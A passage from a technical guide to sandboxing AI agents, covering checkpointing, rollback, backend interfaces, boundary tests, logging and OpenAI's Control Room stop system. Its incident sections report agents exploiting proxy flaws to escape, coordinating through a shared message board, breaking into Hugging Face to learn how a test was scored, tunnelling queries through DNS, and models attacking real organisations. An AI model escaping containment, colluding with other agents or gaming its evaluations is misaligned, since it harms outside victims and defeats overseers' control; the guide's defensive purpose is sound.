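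4. In the background, it uses CRIU, a Linux tool for saving running programs, to write the changed memory to disk.

To return to an earlier state, DeltaBox stops the current program, selects the earlier file layers and starts a new program from the paused copy. If it has deleted the paused copy to save memory, it uses the version on disk.

Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with five other methods on software-repair tasks. CubeSandbox is another sandbox system for agents. The table gives no saving time for repeated commands because that method copied the files only once per task.

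| Method | Average time to save | Average time to restore | What separates different attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy files and repeat commands | Not comparable | 14,221 ms | Processes and files |
| Firecracker snapshots of changes | 648 ms | 2,568 ms | Virtual machines |
| CRIU and file copies | 568 ms | 610 ms | Processes and files |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms | Virtual machines |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | Virtual machines |
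| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | Processes and files |

DeltaBox makes its checkpoints while the agent is waiting for the model's reply, so the 10.83 milliseconds this takes add no delay. Restoring from disk takes 9.29 milliseconds instead of 1.86. When Dong and colleagues replayed 12 searches that tried many solutions, saving and restoring with DeltaBox added 1% to 2% to the time for the model and its actions. Saving and restoring made up 41.5% of the total time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox.

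The same method is useful for training models because many attempts at a task often start from the same state. DeltaBox created up to 64 copies in 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each. Dong and colleagues estimate that this would keep the training processors busy 95% to 97% of the time, compared with 66% to 67% for E2B.

The paused copies use memory, however. Without a limit, memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can skip checkpoints after commands that only read files, delete paused copies it hasn't used recently, and remove states that the search can no longer return to.

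DeltaBox also separates attempts less strongly than the systems that give each attempt its own virtual machine. All attempts at a task share one virtual machine, including its kernel, network proxy and any files outside the project folder. DeltaBox doesn't restore these shared parts, so one attempt could affect another through them. That may be acceptable when every attempt belongs to the same user and task, but code from different customers needs a stronger boundary.

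*Planarian* (2026) describes a similar system made from different parts. The system runs agents in containers, saves memory with CRIU, and saves files with ZFS, a file system that copies data only when it changes. It can also return to an earlier state or start several attempts from the same state.

### Actions that a rollback can't undo

Restoring a sandbox doesn't undo changes made outside it. Suppose the sales agent creates a post, then the harness crashes and restarts from a state saved before the post. The model's context now has no record of the post, so the model may try to create it again.

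Identifiers like the one on the sales agent's post let a service ignore repeated requests, but they fail if the model generates a new identifier when it retries. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence*, using Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B and simulated services. All ten runs that were restored to an earlier state repeated an action that should have happened only once, while none of the ten runs without a restore did.

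A restored state can also contain an approval that the agent has already used. In the same study, a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted a used one in both attempts. A service that kept its own record of used approvals rejected every reuse.

Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the state that the system restores. After a restore, a model compares each new call with the log. If the call is equivalent to an earlier one, the agent receives the recorded result and the action doesn't run again. If it differs, for example in its recipient, the system blocks it until the user explicitly starts a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues haven't tested an implementation, and the model could make mistakes when comparing calls.

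The sales agent can use a simpler version of this repair because it has only one action to protect. The harness, not the model, creates the post's identifier and stores it with the analyst's approval in a permanent record outside the container. After a restart, the harness reads that record instead of restoring an older copy, so a repeated post carries the same identifier.

### What reuse can leak

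A snapshot is safest to share if the backend takes it before any user's code or data enters the sandbox. A snapshot of Python and pandas contains nothing private, but one taken after a script has loaded the sales file also contains customers' names and prices, and every sandbox that starts from it receives them. The same applies to a password in an environment variable.

An unused sandbox in a warm pool contains nobody's data, but one that has finished a task may contain leftover files, running programs or altered libraries. Emptying the scratch folder wouldn't remove all of these, so the backend should delete each sandbox after one task and add a new one to the pool.

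On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to an environment in Codex's cloud version shares the same cached container, according to OpenAI. Codex discards the cache when someone changes the setup scripts, environment variables or secrets. Sharing the cache saves colleagues from repeating the same setup, but a malicious package installed during setup could reach all of them. A company should therefore restrict who can edit a shared environment.

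Even a snapshot without private data can change a script's results. Some packages modify other packages when Python imports them, so including one in the snapshot affects every script that starts from it, even scripts that never import that package. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest leaving such packages out and importing them only when a script uses them. Copies of one snapshot can also produce the same random numbers if Python set up its random-number generator before the backend saved the snapshot. The backend can prevent this by giving the generator in each copy a new starting value.

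Some systems save time by letting different requests share a running program's memory, which can expose one request's data to another. Readie avoids this by creating a separate gVisor container from the snapshot for each script and deleting it afterwards, unless the user asks to keep the session open.

Reusing results creates a different risk, because a similar request may need a different answer. SpecBox stores the results of earlier calls and can return one when a new call to the same tool is similar enough. It does this only for tools that always give the same result for the same input. But requests for second-quarter and third-quarter sales are worded almost identically, so a similarity check might return the wrong quarter's totals. The sales agent could safely reuse a result only if both the code and the data were exactly the same as in the earlier call.

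### The sales agent's remedy

The company keeps the image on its own server, so tasks never wait for a download. It also compiles the libraries to bytecode when it builds the image. Otherwise, every new Python process would have to compile them again, because the container's library folders are read-only and Python can't save bytecode there during a task.

The harness starts the container as soon as the analyst submits her request. Every sales task uses Python, so the harness doesn't need to predict whether the model will call it. If the container takes two to four seconds to start, as most sandboxes did in Zhang and colleagues' test, it will probably be ready before the model finishes writing its first script. The 60-second limit on `run_python` begins only when Python starts, so a slow container doesn't reduce the time available for the analysis.

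Each call still has to import pandas. If this takes one to three seconds, five calls add 5 to 15 seconds to the task. A memory snapshot could remove most of that delay, but the company would have to maintain another system and rebuild the snapshot whenever it updated its libraries. The analyst will spend longer than the delay checking the summary before she approves it, so the company doesn't use snapshots for this agent. It doesn't keep a warm pool either, because an idle container would use memory between tasks to save only a few seconds.

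The decision would change if hundreds of employees used the agent throughout the day. The company could then take a snapshot with Python and pandas loaded but without any sales data and start a new container from it for each call. One snapshot would be enough because the agent uses the same few libraries every time.

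## Making the isolation system replaceable

The sales agent's code runs in a gVisor container, but the company may later want a microVM, for example if it starts running code for other businesses. If gVisor commands appear throughout the harness, developers will have to rewrite much of it before switching. They can avoid this by putting an interface, a fixed set of functions that every backend must support, between the harness and the backend. The harness calls these functions, and a small adapter program translates each call for the backend in use.

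### Reasons to switch backends

Codex needs a common interface because it runs on macOS, Linux and Windows, and no process sandbox works on all three. Other developers want to test an agent on a laptop and then deploy it on servers without maintaining two harnesses.

If someone finds a serious flaw in a company's virtual-machine software, as OpenAI's agents did in several systems in 2026, the company may also want to move its work to another backend until a fix is available. It can do so quickly only if its harness already supports one.

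An interface also makes a company less dependent on one supplier. OpenAI's Agents SDK works with seven sandbox providers (Blaxel, Cloudflare, Daytona, E2B, Modal, Runloop and Vercel) or with a developer's own sandbox, according to Help Net Security. The developer describes the agent's workspace once, in a "Manifest" that lists the local files to mount, the output folders and any storage services to connect. The Manifest makes the files portable, but a developer who switches providers still has to compare how each one isolates code and limits network access.

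Willison's external sandboxes let users replace the agent as well. His three prototypes use the v86 emulator, Apple's container software, and Quicksand, a Microsoft project that runs virtual machines with QEMU. All three accept commands in the same form, so Claude Code, Codex or Pi can use any of them. A user who moves to a cheaper model can keep the same file and network limits, whereas auto mode and Auto-review each belong to one company's product.

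### A minimal interface

The sales agent needs only six functions from its backend:

```python
class Backend:
    def create(self, image): ...              # returns a sandbox ID
    def apply_policy(self, id, policy): ...   # returns the rules in force
    def write_file(self, id, path, text): ...
    def run(self, id, command, seconds): ...  # returns status, output, error
    def read_file(self, id, path): ...
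    def stop(self, id): ...                   # deletes the sandbox
```

The policy states what the code may do and leaves the method to the backend:

```json
{
  "read_only": ["/data/sales.csv"],
  "writable": {"/scratch": "500 MB"},
  "network": [],
  "memory": "2 GB",
  "processes": 64
}
```

The harness applies the policy before the first `run`, so no code runs without limits. Many backends have to set up files and network access when a sandbox starts, so their adapters wait for the policy before starting the sandbox. `apply_policy` returns the rules in force, which the harness compares with the rules it requested. If the backend can't enforce a requested rule, the function returns an error and the task stops.

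Suppose the model has written a script that totals sales by region. The table shows how the company's current backend and Firecracker would each handle the call to run it.

| Function | gVisor container | Firecracker microVM |
|---|---|---|
| `create` | Prepares a container from the image | Prepares a virtual disk from the same image and selects a guest kernel |
| `apply_policy` | Mounts the copy of the sales file read-only, leaves out the network, sets the other limits and starts the container | Puts the copy on a read-only virtual disk, leaves out the network card, sets the other limits and starts the machine |
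| `write_file` | The container system saves the script in `/scratch` | A helper program inside the guest receives the script and saves it in `/scratch` |
| `run` | The container system starts Python, and the Sentry handles its system calls | The helper starts Python, and the guest kernel handles its system calls |
| `stop` | Deletes the container | Shuts down the machine and deletes its disks |

The script prints its totals, so this call doesn't need `read_file`. That method would be useful if the script saved a chart. The model receives the same totals in the same form from both backends. The `create_post` tool doesn't use the interface, so switching backends doesn't affect it.

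The backends still differ in some ways. Each uses part of the 2 gigabytes for its own software, which is the Sentry in one and a complete guest kernel in the other, so a script that barely fits in one may run out of memory in the other. In the microVM, the guest kernel has to enforce the limit of 64 processes because the host can't count them from outside. Code that took over the guest kernel could remove that limit, but it still couldn't use more memory than the host gave the microVM.

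A larger interface would work with fewer backends. If the harness relied on memory snapshots, for example, the company couldn't move to a backend without them. Google Cloud's snapshots work only with gVisor.

### How Codex translates a permission profile

A Codex permission profile combines file and network rules, and Codex translates them for the user's operating system. OpenAI gives some locations symbolic names so the same profile can work on different computers. `:workspace_roots` means the folders the user is working on, and `:minimal` means the system files that common tools need, wherever the operating system keeps them.

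The table shows how three rules translate to each operating system. The macOS and Linux entries follow the simplified examples in Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, and the Windows entries follow Wiesen's account.

| Rule | macOS (Seatbelt) | Linux (bubblewrap) | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let commands write to the project | `(allow file-write* (subpath "/project"))` | `--bind /project /project` | Give the sandbox's identity write access to the folder |
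| Keep `.git` read-only | `(deny file-write* (subpath "/project/.git"))` | `--ro-bind /project/.git /project/.git` | Deny that identity write access to `.git` |
| Block the network | `(deny network*)` | `--unshare-net` | Run commands under the account that the firewall blocks |

The profile hides these details from the user and from most of Codex. Wiesen says putting the Windows setup in a separate program kept Windows-only code out of the main program on other systems.

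The profile can't make the protection equally strong everywhere. On Linux, Codex may have to use a weaker method inside a container that restricts user namespaces. Windows has a fallback called `unelevated` for users who can't complete the administrator setup. Its network isolation is weaker, and it can't enforce every combination of writable and read-only folders. Codex refuses to run a command under rules it can't enforce. OpenAI advises Windows users who need the Linux sandbox to run Codex in WSL, which runs Linux inside Windows.

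Some rules are also less portable than others. Patterns such as `**/*.env` can deny access on every system, but OpenAI recommends exact paths or whole folders for rules that grant access, because patterns work less reliably outside macOS. On Windows, Codex gives the sandbox's accounts read access to a list of common folders that Wiesen calls "best-effort", so a command could fail to read a file there that it could read on a Mac.

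Permission profiles cover only commands on the user's own computer. Codex's cloud version has separate network settings, so a company that uses both has to maintain and compare two policies.

### Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

Kubernetes is software that runs containers across a group of servers. Agent Sandbox, the open-source project related to the Google Cloud service described earlier, adds to Kubernetes a common way to create sandboxes for agents. It supports several isolation systems, including gVisor and Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines.

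With its Python library, the sales agent's harness could use code like this:

```python
sandbox = client.create_sandbox(warmpool="sales", namespace="finance")
try:
    result = sandbox.commands.run("python3 /scratch/totals.py")
finally:
    sandbox.terminate()
```

The harness selects a warm pool called `sales` and a namespace, which is a named section of the cluster. Its code doesn't specify whether the pool uses gVisor or Kata Containers, so an administrator can replace one with the other without changing the harness.

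This interface hides more than a Codex profile, which at least lists the files and network addresses that commands may use. The code above only identifies a pool, and an administrator has to set the file, network and isolation rules elsewhere in Kubernetes. The harness's developer can't tell from the code how strong the boundary is or whether somebody has weakened it. The harness would be safer if it checked the pool's settings before sending any code.

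Even correct settings may have no effect. Kubernetes accepts rules that restrict a container's network connections, but relies on separate network software to enforce them. If that software doesn't support them, Kubernetes still stores the rules, but the containers can connect to anything. An administrator who switches from gVisor to Kata Containers also needs servers that support virtual machines.

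### Inspect and SWE-ReX

Research harnesses use similar interfaces because researchers want to run the same test on a laptop and on a large cluster. Tools in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for testing models, can run commands and read or write files through the same functions whether the sandbox is a Docker container or, with an extension, part of a Kubernetes cluster. The test's author sets network access and other limits in a configuration file that the backend reads.

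SWE-ReX, from the developers of the coding agent SWE-agent, also keeps shell sessions open, so an agent can change folders in one command and continue from there in the next. It starts a small server in the environment where the commands will run, and the harness sends them to that server. The environment can be a local Docker container or a machine at a cloud provider. The agent works the same way in either, but the isolation comes from whichever system runs the server.

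Both projects also have a local option that runs commands directly on the host. This is convenient for debugging or when the whole harness already runs in a sandbox, but by itself it provides no isolation. An agent's tools would call the same functions and return results in the same form with this option, so a harness that runs untrusted code should reject it unless something else isolates the code.

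### Where the same policy has different effects

GitHub (2026) introduced local sandboxes for Copilot, its coding agent, and promised a "consistent isolation experience" across operating systems. The sandboxes use a Microsoft technology called MXC. But GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* shows that the setting for local network access works differently on each system.

The setting is off by default in Copilot's command-line version. Suppose an agent runs a command that starts a test website and then tries to open its home page. With the setting off, this works on Linux, because sandboxed commands have their own private network and can reach servers inside it. On macOS it fails, because the sandbox blocks connections to the user's own computer, even to a server the command itself started.

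The developer might instead start the website outside the sandbox and turn the setting on. On macOS, the agent's command can then connect directly, as long as outbound access is on and Copilot isn't using a proxy. On Linux, the command can't connect directly, but it can reach the site through Copilot's built-in proxy. On Windows, the connection requires a recent enough version of the system, and the setting also lets commands reach other machines on the private network.

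These differences can change between versions. IlSoftware.it wrote earlier that the Copilot app's Linux sandbox couldn't separately control local network access for the commands it started. GitHub now documents the private network instead. A company that relied on tests of the earlier version could be wrong about what its agents can reach.

Rules about particular websites also vary in strength. On macOS and Linux, Copilot's sandbox forces every connection through a proxy that checks the destination. On Windows, it relies on programs to follow the proxy settings, so a program that ignores them can bypass the rules. OpenAI abandoned its first Windows prototype because of this weakness. An administrator who gives every developer the same list of permitted sites therefore can't rely on it to stop hostile code on Windows.

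One protection can weaken another. On Windows, Copilot's credential broker works only when local network access is on, which also lets commands reach the private network. The user has to decide which risk matters more or add rules that block the private addresses, though some programs may ignore those rules.

Backends also differ in speed. Unsloth, which makes software for training and running models, reports that its sandbox adds 50 milliseconds to each tool call with bubblewrap on Linux, 110 with Seatbelt on macOS and 164 with MXC on Windows. Over 20 calls, the difference between Linux and Windows would be about 2.3 seconds. These are the company's own figures, and differences between the computers it used may explain part of the gap.

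### Tencent's test of gVisor

Programs may behave differently in two backends that enforce the same policy. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents a large comparison of gVisor with ordinary containers. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train models that write and repair software.

Compatibility is particularly important during training, when the model attempts a programming task and receives a reward if its program passes the tests. If the sandbox makes a correct program fail, training may teach the model to avoid a good solution.

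Tan and colleagues ran 74,379 cases from ten datasets in both an ordinary container and gVisor. They then fixed problems they found and tested gVisor again. The table gives the share of cases that passed.

| Dataset | Cases | Ordinary container | gVisor before repairs | gVisor after repairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| terminal-bench2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 1,632 | 70.16% | 72.49% | 73.16% |
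| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 93.00% | 92.67% | 93.00% |
| SWE-bench Not Verified | 1,794 | 97.94% | 97.94% | 97.94% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 90.15% | 90.97% | 90.97% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 100.00% | 99.60% | 100.00% |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 86.75% | 88.27% | 88.27% |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.77% |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
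| **All cases** | **74,379** | **86.78%** | **85.18%** | **86.91%** |

The results from ordinary containers are the native baseline. In those containers, 13.22% of cases failed because of faulty tests, missing software and other problems, compared with 14.82% under gVisor. The overall difference was only 1.6 percentage points, or about 1,190 cases, but a tester who saw only the gVisor results might blame gVisor for every failure.

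Most Multi-SWE-RL cases failed in both kinds of container because Tencent was still adapting its evaluation software to that dataset. The very low pass rate of 27% therefore provides little evidence about gVisor, but the seven-point gap before the repairs suggests a compatibility problem.

Most failures specific to gVisor came from a few software projects, so one repair could fix hundreds of cases. For example, 16 tests in the file-synchronising program Syncthing failed because gVisor lacked a system call for copying part of one file into another. Tencent added the call. More than ten of Tencent's repairs are now in gVisor's main version, so other users benefit too.

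### Faults in gVisor and faults in the tests

Tencent found one genuine gVisor fault because its servers' processors were unusually busy. The load came from tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open, which used 96.6% of a processor core in each gVisor container and almost nothing in an ordinary container.

The fault was in gVisor's version of `poll`, a system call that lets a program wait until one of several files or connections is ready. The program gives the kernel a list in which each entry has one field for the events to wait for and another for the result. Linux writes only to the result field, but gVisor also changed the events field. As a result, a library that tmux uses couldn't properly remove closed files from its list. Every later call to `poll` returned an error immediately instead of waiting, and tmux kept retrying. After Tencent corrected gVisor, the extra processor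 use disappeared.

A pass rate might never have revealed this fault, because a program can waste a processor core and still give the right answer. A comparison of backends therefore also needs to measure time, memory and processor use.

A bug in a test of Jekyll, a program that builds websites, caused a failure that looked like another gVisor fault. The test supplied a setting as the wrong type of data, so it didn't load a plugin it needed. It could still pass if an earlier test had loaded the plugin. Because the tests ran in random order, this one failed about a third of the time on any system. It happened to pass in the ordinary container and fail in gVisor.

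Some differences come from timing. Gradle, a tool that builds software, sometimes tried to delete a folder while another part of the same build was still writing to it. The deletion failed often under gVisor, but it also failed in five of seven attempts in an ordinary container. System calls take longer in gVisor, which made the conflict more likely without causing it. Tencent fixed the build by deleting the old files in one command and running the tests in the next.

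Tencent couldn't investigate thousands of differences by hand, so it used AI agents to read the logs and source code and suggest a cause. The team reviewed more than 100 representative cases in depth, and engineers still check the proposed repairs.

### How far to trust the result

After the repairs, gVisor's overall pass rate was 0.13 percentage points higher than the native rate, but this doesn't mean that gVisor runs programs more correctly than Linux. Three datasets, terminal-bench2, Multi-SWE-RL and SWE-smith, still had about 90 fewer passes combined under gVisor than in ordinary containers. Four other datasets had about 186 more, which hid those losses in the total.

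gVisor was already ahead by 2.3 points on Multi-SWE-bench before any repairs. It's hard to see why a reimplementation of Linux would make correct programs pass more often, so random failures and differences in timing probably explain much of the gap. Tan and colleagues repeated some tests to rule out one-off failures, but only on their core datasets. They also investigated cases that failed only under gVisor and report a single set of native results. Some of the improvement could therefore come from unreliable tests that passed on a later attempt.

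The authors chose gVisor for Tencent, run the system they assessed, and published the results on gVisor's own website, so they had reasons to want a favourable result. But the size of the test and the public fixes make their main conclusion credible for similar programming work. The tests cover code that runs on CPUs, not GPUs, and they compare whether programs work, not whether gVisor contains hostile ones.

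### Checking a new backend

A new backend has to run the sales agent's programs correctly and block everything the old one blocked. GitLab warns that an agent's run can succeed without any protection, so a successful run is not evidence that the new backend is as restrictive as the old one.

For now, the company writes only the gVisor adapter, because a second backend would need updates and tests even if nobody used it. If it later adds a microVM, it should check it as follows:

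1. **Keep everything else the same.** Use the same image, libraries, sales file and policy in both backends. Save scripts from real tasks, so that the model doesn't write different code for each test.
2. **Run every script several times in an ordinary container, gVisor and the microVM.** Compare the totals, error messages, time, memory and processor use. Use invented sales data, since the ordinary container has a weaker boundary.
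3. **Count the disagreements in both directions.** Record how many scripts pass only in the old backend and how many pass only in the new one. Two backends with the same pass rate can fail on different scripts.
4. **Find the cause of each new failure.** If the script also fails in the ordinary container, examine the script and its setup first. Otherwise, look for missing system features, then timing and configuration differences. When the company repairs a fault, it should add the failed script to its permanent tests.
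5. **Try every forbidden action.** Harmless test scripts should try to read a dummy payroll file, change the sales file, write outside `/scratch` and contact a test server by name and by numeric address. Other scripts should exceed each limit on time, memory, processes and disk space.
6. **Check that those actions fail for the right reason.** A connection also fails if the test server is switched off. The company should run the same script in a test environment that permits the connection and confirm that it succeeds there.
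7. **Compare the rules in force with the requested policy.** The adapter should report which component enforces each rule, so that the company knows which limits depend on the guest kernel. A policy with an unsupported rule should produce an error.
8. **Move a few real tasks first and keep the old backend ready.** Repeat the tests after updates to the backend, the operating system or the adapter.

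The company needs different standards for the two kinds of test. It can accept a small difference in speed or rewrite a script that fails in the new backend. But if a script can open the dummy payroll file, the company shouldn't use that backend for real data until it has fixed the fault.

Even if a compatibility test runs 50 representative scripts and all of them give the same results in both backends, the true share of scripts that behave differently could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. With 300 scripts, the upper limit falls to about 1%. The sales agent uses the same few libraries every quarter, so 50 varied scripts are a reasonable start. Tencent needed a much larger test because its agents can encounter almost any software project.

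## Testing the limits, monitoring runs and stopping them

The tests for a new backend can also reveal mistakes in the one a company already uses. A sandbox may lose its protection after an update or settings change, but the agent still finishes its tasks, so nobody has a reason to check it. The company needs to test the limits regularly, keep records of real runs, and have a way to stop a run that goes wrong.

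### Testing each rule from inside

The test for each rule should include one action that the policy permits and one that it forbids. If the forbidden action succeeds, the rule isn't working. If both actions fail, the test may be faulty.

GitLab's coding agents, for example, run as automated jobs, called flows, inside Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime (SRT). GitLab suggests testing the sandbox with a flow that prints evidence of whether it works. The table applies this idea to the default rules in GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*.

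| Rule | Should work | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Contact the company's own GitLab site | Contact an outside test site |
| Reading | Open a file in the project | Open a dummy key in `~/.ssh` |
| Writing | Create a file in the working folder | Create a file in `/opt` |
| Sandbox settings | Create a file in `/tmp` | Change a file in `/var/tmp/.gitlab-sandbox` |

A test of the sandbox's limits has to run in the same place as the agent's commands. GitLab lets a project define a setup script that installs software before the flow starts, but this script runs outside the sandbox, so a test placed there would check the wrong environment. The script can also read every variable in the flow, including the login token of the user who started the flow. GitLab therefore recommends that a security reviewer approve any change to the file that contains the script.

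Some rules depend on a combination of settings. In GitLab's flexible mode, a project can add domains to the administrator's allowlist. In strict mode, GitLab ignores these additions but still blocks any domains the project has blocked. A test can add a harmless domain to the project's allowed domains and check whether the flow can reach it.

Another setting permits more than 100 domains that developers commonly use, including Google's and Amazon's storage services. GitLab warns that an agent could send data out through these domains, so the test should also include one of them.

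A fixed script should make the test attempts, because a model might skip one or report it wrongly. The test should also run often. GitLab's sandbox works only if the job's image contains SRT and the job has permission to create isolated views of the system, so a pass on one server is weak evidence that the sandbox will work for a later flow on another.

### When the sandbox can't start

If SRT is missing or can't create the sandbox, GitLab by default runs the flow unsandboxed and puts a warning in the job's log. The network rules then don't apply, so the flow can contact anything the server can. GitLab chose this default to keep flows working, but an administrator who doesn't read the log won't know that the flow ran without the sandbox.

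Since version 19.6, GitLab has offered a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". When it is on, a job fails if the sandbox is unavailable, and individual projects can't override the setting. GitHub's Copilot fails closed by default.

GitLab's stricter setting checks that the job contains a command called `srt`, but a project with its own image or setup script controls which program has that name. The check could pass even if the program isolates nothing, and GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation for such projects.

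A boundary test is better evidence because it checks what the code can do. But a hostile image could also contain a version of Python that prints false results. For the network rule, the company can check the test site's own log to see whether a connection arrived. It can also put a firewall around the server, as GitLab recommends, so that some network limits remain if the sandbox doesn't start.

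### What to record

Ordinary security software records that a process started, a file changed or a program tried to open a connection. OpenAI notes that these records leave security staff to work out why Codex did something and what its user wanted. Codex can therefore send its own records to a company's logging system:

- the user's prompts
- decisions to approve or refuse a tool call
- the results of tool calls
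- the use of MCP servers
- connections that the network proxy allowed or blocked

Suppose Codex uploads a large archive at midnight and triggers an alert. The alert would look the same whether the upload was a backup or a theft. The prompts would show whether a developer had asked for a backup, and the other records would show who or what approved the upload and where it went.

At OpenAI, an AI system reads the Codex logs after an alert and tries to distinguish expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from activity that needs a response. The security team then reviews the system's analysis. OpenAI also uses the logs to find rules that need adjusting, for example by counting how often the sandbox blocks a connection or prompts for approval.

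The logs need protection too, because tool results can contain confidential data. The sales agent's log includes any customer names that a script prints, so the company restricts access to people who may read the sales file. The harness writes the log outside the container, where the model's code can't change it.

Logs can also carry an attack to another agent. After the February phishing exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the malicious prompt in Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read messages there. Anthropic added a unique piece of text to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. An AI system that reviews logs faces the same danger, so it shouldn't have permission to change anything important.

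For the sales agent, the harness records the analyst's request, every script and its result, the draft post, her decision and the tracker's reply, all under one task number. The container has no proxy to record blocked connections. The harness has to keep both the script and its error message, because an attempt to use the network appears only there.

A monitor that checks each record separately may miss a problem that develops over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests hadn't covered, so the company paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control. OpenAI explains that a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted.

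### Activity that a virtual machine hides

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers. It watches the programs on each computer and can alert the security team or stop a suspicious process. EDR can't monitor the agent's work in Claude Cowork, because Cowork's whole virtual machine shows up as a single hypervisor process.

Anthropic lets administrators export Cowork's event logs, which helps them reconstruct what happened, but it acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. If a script in the virtual machine starts deleting files from a shared folder, an administrator who collects the log an hour later can explain the loss but is too late to prevent it. The exported log also contains only the events that Cowork records, while endpoint detection and response (EDR) software can often collect evidence that an application's developer didn't think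 to include.

A company could install monitoring software inside the virtual machine, though code that took over the guest kernel could disable it. gVisor makes outside monitoring easier because the Sentry handles the container's system calls and can report them to a program on the host. Anthropic advises other developers to discuss visibility with customers early.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

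During certain training runs and tests, OpenAI's agents were supposed to reach the network only through Artifactory, a proxy that supplies software packages. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, recounts how the agents began looking for a way onto the internet around April and found one by late May, using previously unknown flaws in the proxy. They also used Artifactory as a message board, where they divided up work.

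In July, during a cybersecurity test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained credentials for its internal systems and searched its Slack messages for information about the test. Green says the agents expected to find the answers at Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that they seemed mainly interested in how the test's scoring program worked. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

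The design depended heavily on Artifactory, which was the agents' only way out and also a place where separately isolated agents could leave text for each other. Before the agents found the flaws, a boundary test would probably have passed, because direct connections to the internet would have failed as intended.

Monitoring gave OpenAI a chance to respond in late May, when an internal team saw an agent use the message board, but the team did nothing. OpenAI acted on 4 and 5 July, after the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory, but rebuilt the machine without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on one of OpenAI's research clusters.

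Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), on 20 July the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers.

OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and tested them with simulated attacks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It also required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during training by trial and error or an evaluation. When the monitor flags something, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

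In September, another model in training got out through a configuration mistake. It sent questions to an outside chatbot by hiding them in domain name lookups (DNS requests). The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, but Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* reports that OpenAI took two and a half hours to cut off the experiment, much longer than expected under the company's 30-minute rule.

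OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. A boundary test might have found the September mistake if it had tried to look up an unapproved name as well as open an ordinary connection.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

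In a cybersecurity evaluation, a model should be able to attack only systems set up for the test. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that went back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the evaluations were misconfigured. It also reports that Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and that 15 systems ran it.

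The evaluations gave models a reason to attack and left real systems within their reach. Even a model that tries to stay within the rules may mistake a real system for a practice target, so the network has to keep real systems out of reach. Attempting a forbidden connection to a harmless outside server before each evaluation would probably have revealed the misconfiguration.

Anthropic discovered the incidents itself, according to Green. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it described halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026) that Anthropic had since disclosed a fourth incident.

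### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI announced a faster way to stop its research agents in November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a job's access to its models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works like this:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job gets an identifier from Control Room. If the job involves agents, OpenAI must already have approved a safety case, which is a written argument that the job is safe enough to run.
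2. Whenever the job needs a model's output, it sends its identifier to an inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, an engineer or an automatic monitor sends its identifier to Control Room. The engines then refuse the job's requests, whichever model or server it tries to use.

OpenAI built the stop control into its inference engines rather than into each research program. Researchers write many programs and change them constantly, so a mistake in one could disable a control built into it. There are far fewer kinds of inference engine, and every request for model output has to go through one. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the delay in stopping a run comes from a cache that helps Control Room handle the volume of requests. An engine can presumably rely on a recent permission for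 a short time after Control Room has cancelled it. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

Control Room fails closed, so if it stops working, the inference engines refuse all research requests until it recovers. At launch, this applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest within days. OpenAI also searches continuously for engines started without Control Room. Its public products have separate controls.

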